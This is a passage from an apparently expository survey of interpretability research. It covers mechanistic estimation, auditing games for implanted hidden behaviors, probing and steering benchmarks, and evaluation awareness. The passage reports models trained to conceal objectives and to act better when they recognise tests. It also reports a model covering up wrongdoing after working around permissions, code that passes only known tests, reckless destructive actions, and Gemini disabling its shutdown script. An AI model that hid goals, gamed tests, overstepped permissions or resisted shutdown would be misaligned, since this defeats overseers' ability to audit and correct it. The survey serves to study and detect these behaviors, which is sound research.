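The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output 1 only when a neuron's value exceeded 3, which happened very rarely in some networks. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. By the formula above, sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times as much computation.

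These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code. The center has also matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random instances. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three of them, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

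These results are advances in estimation, and their large margin over sampling is surprising because sampling is the obvious choice for this task. But the method works because random weights make activations nearly normally distributed, and a random network hasn't learned anything, so the results don't show that anyone can read a mechanism produced by training. The center describes random networks as the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the much harder inductive step.

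### The public challenge

To improve its methods for random networks, the center organized a contest with AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that estimated the average output of each neuron in a random MLP's last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

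In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), compares the published entries. Many of the leading ones used quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random. One new mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than a version of the center's method, but still had about eight times the error of quasi-Monte Carlo on the same networks.

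One strong entry combined the two approaches by calculating the first nine layers mechanistically and using the result to correct an estimate from sampling. This reduced the error by about 18%. Understanding part of a network can therefore be useful even when it can't replace running the network.

The principle is that a good estimator exists, not that contestants will find it within weeks, so the Phase 1 results don't refute it. They do show that the known mechanistic methods lose to good sampling in deep networks. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This is a reasonable way to encourage new algorithms, but a mechanistic win in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence that these methods can handle depth, their main weakness. Phase 2 closed on October 17, and the winners were due to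 be announced on November 15.

### A stronger conjecture fails

The center had also hoped to prove a conjecture stronger than the principle, that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total squared error when the errors are added up over all budgets. Sampling's total is infinite, because its squared error with $t$ runs is proportional to $1/t$ and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ is infinite. For a finite total, the mechanistic estimator's squared error would have to shrink slightly faster than $1/t$.

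On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample disproves one formal version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. They checked it in Lean, a system for computer-verified proofs.

The conjecture mattered because a finite total is a purely formal property. If mechanistic estimators always had it, researchers could have told an AI system to search for estimators with finite totals, without defining "mechanistic". The substitute would still have been imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has a finite total but isn't mechanistic.

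Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the Matching Sampling Principle, which is reasonable because an estimator can match sampling without beating it. But the principle depends on a word that nobody has defined formally, so for now nobody can prove or disprove it in general. They also call the roughly one person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

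### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

For trained networks, the standard has been hard to meet even at tiny sizes. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of small trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family learns to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The center believes it more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters. It failed to understand one with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers, despite substantial effort.

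Hilton would consider even matching sampling on the 432-parameter model a major research breakthrough, and full understanding would be harder still. The center measures understanding by "surprise accounting", which counts the bits of surprise that remain about a model's accuracy after someone has explained it. An explanation is complete when its total surprise, including any surprising calculations it relies on, is no greater than the amount of optimization that went into selecting the model.

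Hilton argues that ambitious interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. The 432-parameter model supports this view, because if nobody can explain a network of that size well enough to match sampling, it is hard to know what a partial explanation of a network with billions of weights is missing. But a small network may be unusually hard to read because its computation is packed into so few weights, in which case researchers could make progress on large models without first explaining small ones.

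For frontier models, Winer lists several things the center still needs, including a way to detect structure as training adds it and a way to handle real inputs. The experiments used inputs generated by a simple formula, but nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into ChatGPT.

### Passing without understanding

The standard has practical advantages over the others in this debate. Its score has a clear meaning. For example, an estimate that is as accurate as 10,000 runs but uses only as much computation as 100 saves 99% of the computation. The baseline is built in, and nobody has to judge whether an explanation seems insightful. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* describes the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

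People must still decide whether a method counts as mechanistic, a question the contest avoided by allowing any method. The organizers also needed human reviewers to catch entrants who hid computation from the program that counted it.

One objection is that an estimator could pass without anyone understanding anything about the model. The center accepts that this could happen. It believes that most networks contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully, so its explanations, which are meant for an algorithm rather than a person, may be as long and unreadable as the networks themselves. The center contrasts its goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for.

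Mechanistic estimates are useful for measuring a failure rate and reducing it. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate even if no failure had occurred in testing. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the basic idea by training a very small network on mechanistic estimates, although ordinary training was slightly more efficient. The estimates are of little use for learning why the model fails or whether the developers defined failure correctly.

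Unreadable explanations are also harder to trust. Wu and colleagues could check their estimates against about 17 billion samples, but nobody could check an estimate of $10^{-18}$ by sampling. With a readable explanation, a person might notice that it had overlooked a trigger shared by all three conditions. The center doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. It argues that a proof of the second version of the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness in training. No one has such a proof for networks in general, and a guarantee on average would still allow a bad estimate for the particular model a company wants to release.

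## Success at finding hidden behavior in audits

An auditing task has a known answer because developers deliberately trained the hidden behavior into the model, whereas nobody can check an estimated failure rate of $10^{-18}$.

### The parts of an auditing task

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An audit of such a model has five parts:

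- The implanted behavior, here the favoritism toward Anthropic. The developers have to confirm that the model shows it and doesn't simply admit it when asked.
- The investigators' access. They may only be able to chat with the model, or they may also have its activations, weights or training data.
- A limit on time or computation.
- The scoring rule, which sets how many guesses the investigators get and how close a guess has to be. "It flatters people" might or might not count.
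- The comparison group, which has the same model, limit and number of guesses but not the tool on trial.

Without a comparison group, a high success rate may only mean that the behavior was easy to find.

The models also have to be held out, meaning that nobody used them to design or tune the method. A threshold chosen because it revealed the hidden behavior in one model may reveal nothing in the next. Holding out whole behaviors and training methods is better still, since hidden behaviors learned from the same kind of data may be detectable in the same way. Human investigators can't repeat an audit they have completed, because they already know the answer.

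### Four teams and one hidden motive

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal its reason for doing so. It ended up with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The single motive behind these habits was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

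Three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The audit therefore can't separate the benefit of examining the model's internals from the benefit of reading its training data.

AI investigators can repeat the game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would be right about 75% of the time, so much of the difficulty may be in telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

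Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing. But Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the training data that caused it. In effect, the auditors used sparse autoencoders to find good search terms. That is useful, but it would not help if the relevant data were extremely rare or if no particular data were responsible.

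The 13% and 42% results also come from the same game Anthropic used to develop its agents, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may make them unrepresentative.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new attempt to find hidden behavior without the training data. The method uses two extra copies of the model. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that if the text is enough to rebuild the activation, it must describe what the activation contains.

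Auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with this method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Although the success rate is low, this is better evidence than the 2025 successes that reading a model's internals helps, because these auditors could not look up the answer in the training data.

The texts can still be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a document that didn't contain it. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other means. An invented motive would be much harder to catch than an invented phrase, which is easy to check by rereading the document.

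### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing methods on one model can't show which of them work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others are narrower. One model subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it appears to be generating training data.

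For each behavior, the researchers trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each pair to conceal the behavior, using a milder method that taught the model to imitate replies that reveal nothing and a stricter one that also penalized confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and on about 2% after the stricter form. For conversation-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

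The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target generates text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the target continues text outside any conversation. The agent can write the inputs for these tools itself or have a second model generate up to 100 varied ones at once.

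| Additional tool | Behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, agent's own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The agent did best with black-box tools, but only when another model supplied the inputs.

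The white-box tools were SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with milder concealment, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with milder concealment, they changed it by less than a point. With stricter concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

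These last differences may be chance. Each training condition has 14 models and 16 runs per model, or 224 runs for each tool. At a success rate near 35%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65}{224}}\approx 3.2$$

percentage points. The three best tools led by 16 to 22 points over 896 runs, which is far too much for chance.

Another problem with the one clear gain for white-box tools is that Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models and then included those models in the results. All 12 had the milder concealment training, and 6 of them are among the 14 models in the group where white-box tools helped.

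The paper showcases SAEs on one of those six models, which criticizes proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools that used generated inputs. Tuning may have helped every tool here, but with text completion the agent also found 82.6% of behaviors in document-trained models with stricter concealment, none of which the researchers had used for tuning. It found 86.6% in those with milder concealment.

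The success of the black-box tools may depend on how developers implanted the behaviors. A model recently trained on 40,000 documents about its own misbehavior is likely to reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, similarly exposed the model that favors Anthropic researchers. It generated messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A model whose behavior arose without such data might have no comparable text to reproduce.

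On conversation-trained models with stricter concealment, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by 2.1 points. No one knows which group of models most resembles a future model that hides something on its own, so it would be unwise to rely on results from the easy groups.

The scoring is also generous, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed with the tenth. This is fair for comparing tools because the same rule applies to all of them, but in a real audit someone would have to investigate every wrong guess.

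### Why good evidence may not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a model saw only the tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. In another, a judge who knew the behavior decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well by themselves often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

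In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway, which reveals nothing.

Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model toward honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those. Petri's default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, so when the agent had Petri's transcripts, it tested for things like self-preservation and missed behaviors it would have found by chatting. For example, one set of models withholds information when users might harm animals. The agent found this in 60 of 64 runs by chatting but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help the agent find another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

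The agent also had trouble turning relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that passes only the known tests and presents it as a full solution. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for this kind of cheating.

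A more capable investigator would probably make better use of this evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the best model now available. But the evidence in the programming case was also limited, because the feature identified a topic and not what the model did with it. Tracing how the model uses the test cases to write its answer would have left much less to guess.

### Extracting a secret

In a simpler kind of audit, the auditor looks for one hidden fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three models to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second answers as if it knows the user's gender. The third obeys instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text, without revealing what they say. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from one exchange,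 with or without a tool's output.

When an investigator asked about the secret directly, the best method was prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". It let the investigator discover the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in those two cases, but less. Almost no method revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular word. Prefilling did notably better when the investigators also asked for the word in another language.

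Reading activations does poorly on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. On ordinary requests that required the model to use the secret, the logit lens and SAEs improved the guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also applied these tools to the original model, where they didn't help, except with Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. The tools were therefore probably detecting the secret itself.

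The study's first draft was more favorable to white-box methods. For two of the models, the researchers had trained only on material connected to the secret, which biased the activations toward it in general and made white-box tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word. In the revised version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat and the advantage disappeared, so the first result was mostly due to the narrow training.

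Other groups reuse models like these, so such a flaw can carry over into their work. *Activation Oracles* takes three of its four auditing tasks from this study.

Prompting isn't always the most effective method. Sheshadri and colleagues point to a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Asking such a model to do better may not help much, since it is already hiding what it can do.

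### Behavior that nobody planted

A planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one. Developers usually add it with brief extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of what a model represents. A tendency that developed over months of training on many kinds of data could spread much more widely.

The one systematic test on natural behaviors is discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected model behavior and explains it by editing the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of those edits. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

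This matters for auditing because the models had no artificial secret to leak. But the task differs from auditing, since the agents started from a behavior that someone had already found. A tool could fail at this task and still lead investigators to something they would not have thought to look for.

Auditors of commercial models don't know in advance what hidden behavior, if any, there is to find. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company's standard tests found misbehavior in 0% of cases, an unexpected drop from earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers computed a vector that represented this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%.

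The intervention exposed a broken measurement before release, which makes it one of the most useful things interpretability researchers have done. But the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the vector only partially suppressed the awareness, the tests contained unusual temptations, and subtracting any large vector can disturb a model in other ways.

Nobody had to know how the model recognizes a test, or how that recognition leads to good behavior. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler vector, although researchers had hoped they would yield cleaner directions for such purposes.

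### What internal methods found in 2026

The main concern is still whether a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which generate text from a model's activations, in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One test gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Even when Claude declined and wrote nothing about a test, the text generated from its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

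Claude showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

The low figure for real use is a helpful control because it shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But the copy of Claude that writes these texts can also recognize a staged scenario, so it may be inferring that the material looks like a test rather than reading a thought that affects the original model's behavior. Changing the activations, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, is the better way to check. Anthropic also did this with Mythos Preview, and suppressing its representations of being tested increased deceptive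 behavior more than it did in other recent models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives a large role to analyses of the model's internals. The company monitored activations on transcripts from training and studied which representations influence destructive actions. It also examined two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, the model had worked around its permissions, and in the other it had seen the correct answer to its task. Real audits also have deadlines. Anthropic gave an early version of the model a 24-hour alignment review before allowing its staff to use it widely.

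Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal representations indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. This helps distinguish a model that makes a mistake from one that ignores a rule. These problems need different remedies. But the evidence of awareness is reliable only if the representations are labeled correctly.

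Internal methods also helped in two smaller investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible. After Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the same method produced text about avoiding detection. The language case is more convincing because researchers could confirm the diagnosis by checking the training data.

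Auditors can often find or explain a behavior just by reading what the model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 openly expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its assigned math problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

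### Which successes count for which program

By the pragmatic program's standard, all of these results count as progress if the method helped, including the black-box results. AuditBench provides the kind of feedback that the program's researchers want. The Sonnet 4.5 audit counts as progress only by this standard.

The ambitious program deserves partial credit for the SAE successes. An SAE doesn't need to be given the concepts to find, which helped in the 2025 game because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. The successes are evidence that some feature labels correspond to something real in the model. They are only weak evidence that anyone understands the computation, since a rough label was enough to start a search.

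Natural language autoencoders are harder to classify because their training goal resembles EleutherAI's test of running a model on written descriptions, but their 12% to 15% success rate in audits measures usefulness. An auditor can succeed by using one correct theme in an otherwise unreliable text. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy would be better evidence of understanding, provided the texts are also true.

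A success counts fully for the ambitious program only if investigators work out the hidden behavior from a mechanism and confirm it by running the model. They must also do better than a comparison group that put the same effort into prompting. Otherwise, as Zhong and colleagues argue about their Pando models, the internal tool may only have found what good questions would have revealed. None of these audits meets this standard. The analyses of destructive actions in Mythos Preview come closest in method because investigators looked for the representations behind the behavior, but they had already seen that behavior when they started.

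Audits also don't yet test the main promise of ambitious interpretability, which is to rule out hidden failures. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something, and uses a method that finds 58% of hidden behaviors and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.42}{0.10\times0.42+0.90}\approx 4.5\%.$$

With a method that finds only 22%, about the average on the hardest AuditBench models, it falls to 8%. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behavior and the agent always makes ten guesses. An auditing game for ambitious interpretability would include some models with nothing planted, let investigators answer "nothing", and have them justify that answer from the model's internal workings.

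## Whether simple methods do as well

The agent in AuditBench did best with black-box tools, which raises the question of what looking inside a model adds. To meet the baseline standard, an interpretability method has to do better on a task fixed in advance than prompting, linear probes, simple steering and reading the model's written reasoning, given comparable data and resources. Researchers have to fix the task in advance because if they try twenty tasks, their favored method will probably win on one by luck.

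Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, turned the standard into a procedure. They imagine a practitioner who has a set $B$ of probing methods, tries them all on validation data, and uses whichever does best. If $m^*(S)$ is the method in a set $S$ with the best validation score, the value of adding a new method $n$ is

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B\cup\{n\})\big)-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big).$$

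AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The gain is negative if the new method looks best on the validation data but does worse on the test data. If the method were chosen by its test score instead, the gain could never be negative.

### How a result shrinks

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that probes using SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset about biological misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on many datasets, SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of them.

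One difference was that Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%.

A ninefold increase looks impressive, but the SAE probes could now use the whole prompt and the ordinary probes still saw one token. Anthropic had tried to make this fair by also taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. This works poorly, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns where to look:

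$$\text{score}=\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v).$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and $v$ is the classification vector. Once the baselines included this probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from using the whole prompt.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

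### Probes on 113 datasets

The full study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The main model was Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

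The researchers expected SAEs to help most when data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. They tested this with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the labels flipped. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions. With plenty of clean data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and overall performance fell slightly.

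SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The description was accurate for English text, but it suggested a broader concept than the feature represented.

Later work has mostly confirmed these results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so a poor SAE score can't be explained by the model not using the concept being tested. Linear probes scored 0.974 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. The probes were tested only on the 4,096 most common features, which have plenty of labeled examples. In October, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presented a design that beats other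 SAEs on a standard set of SAE tests but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), however, describes a setting where linear probes fail too. Suppose the training examples combine concept 1 with concept 2, or 2 with 3, and the test examples combine 1 with 3. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations can produce the same activation, so no linear rule can classify them all correctly. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts that accounts for each activation, recovered the concepts. SAEs, which replace this search with one pass through a trained encoder, did not. The idea of sparse features may therefore be sounder than SAEs, the usual tool for finding them.

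### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a closer test on a task that matters for safety. A probe had to detect whether a user's request was harmful, even when the user added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-looking text.

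They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. They predicted that SAE probes would generalize better to the test prompts, because a probe built on a few real concepts should not rely on superficial patterns.

An ordinary linear probe generalized better than SAE features, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Small groups of features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUC on new prompts fell by 0.048.

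The baseline was so close to perfect that SAEs could not beat it by much, so the task could reveal a weakness but not an advantage. The failed prediction is still informative because the researchers chose the task expecting SAEs to do better.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, and it worked because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe too.

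Smith and colleagues did not consider this result alone enough to change course, but together with other groups' negative results, it led them to give SAE research lower priority. Shone and Dunlap's later attempt to detect harmful text with individual neurons supports the same conclusion.

### Steering a model toward a concept

The best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers steering as well as detection. It uses 500 concepts from the labels of published SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples and harder test examples, such as sentences that used a related word in another sense.

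In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall, as when the model ignores the instruction and just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge".

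| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering with it. Difference in means takes the average activation when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent.

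Prompting won the steering test easily, but not every simple method beat SAEs. The linear probe was worse than SAEs at steering, though it was excellent at detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' weak results. Choosing features with labeled data instead closed about nine tenths of the gap between SAEs and the best detection method, but it didn't improve steering.

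Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain that a feature that is active on a concept may not make the model write about it. For example, turning up a feature that was active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and turning it up to the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. They suggest testing each feature by turning it up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote become more likely.

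Keeping only features that passed the selection test raised the SAE steering score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B to 0.546, nearly three times the 0.191 reported in AxBench. Comparing these two scores overstates the effect of selection, because SAEs scored 0.293 in the study's own setup without it. The study also excluded concepts whose features steered poorly, while the scores for rival methods covered all 500 concepts. Prompting still scored higher, at 1.075.

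Other studies also found that feature selection matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that a similar filter improved steering in three models, though the relative gain was smallest for the largest model. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features most correlated with a behavior are often not the best for steering toward it.

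The strongest defense of SAEs is Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting also improved, probably because the labels were simpler, and still scored higher than SAE steering.

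They also object that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow prompts. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball, but it matters more if the question is whether a feature's label is right. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it a poor way to run a product, but it can still be a good test of a label.

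Prompting is still the best way to steer a model, which was AxBench's main finding. However, AxBench's very low score for SAEs has not held up, because poor labels and poor feature selection accounted for much of the shortfall.

### Locating a computation

Prompting can't find where in a network a computation happens, so the simple alternatives for such tasks are random components and the network's raw coordinates. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets up contests on two tasks of this kind, with hidden test data so that entrants can't tune their methods to the answers.

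One contest compares methods for finding circuits. Each method was used to build circuits of many sizes, which were scored by how far their behavior was from the full model's, with 0 being a perfect match. For GPT-2 small on the task of naming the indirect object, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03, so the methods clearly do better than chance.

In the other contest, methods try to find a variable inside a model. For example, people carry a one when they add 17 and 25, but not when they add 30 and 47. If a model also has a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions trained to pass this test gave the expected answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers. Selected raw coordinates gave it 47% of the time, SAE features 38%, and copying the whole activation 35%.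 In Gemma 2 2B, every method performed at chance, so that model may not have a carry variable.

SAE features generally did no better than raw coordinates on other tasks too. This is more damaging than losing to prompting, because SAEs are supposed to provide better units than raw coordinates.

Mueller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the field has made real progress, since some methods clearly outperform others. Their results support this conclusion for methods that locate things inside a model. The results are weaker evidence of progress in understanding, because the researchers supplied the algorithm and the methods only had to find where it fit in the model.

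*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams improved on these scores later in 2025. In the circuit contest, teams gained by averaging several methods and discarding connections whose effect switched between positive and negative. The gains in matching the model were often small because little room for improvement remained. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, for instance, the best score improved from 0.05 to 0.04. In the variable contest, one team made significant gains, partly with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can score perfectly even on random networks, so these gains count as progress only if the same maps fail on those networks.

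### Gemini and the shutdown script

Sometimes researchers can answer a question with a simple method alone, as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its shutdown script. Gemini had been told that requesting its next math problem would trigger a shutdown. It disabled the script even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down", which could have been an early sign of a model protecting itself.

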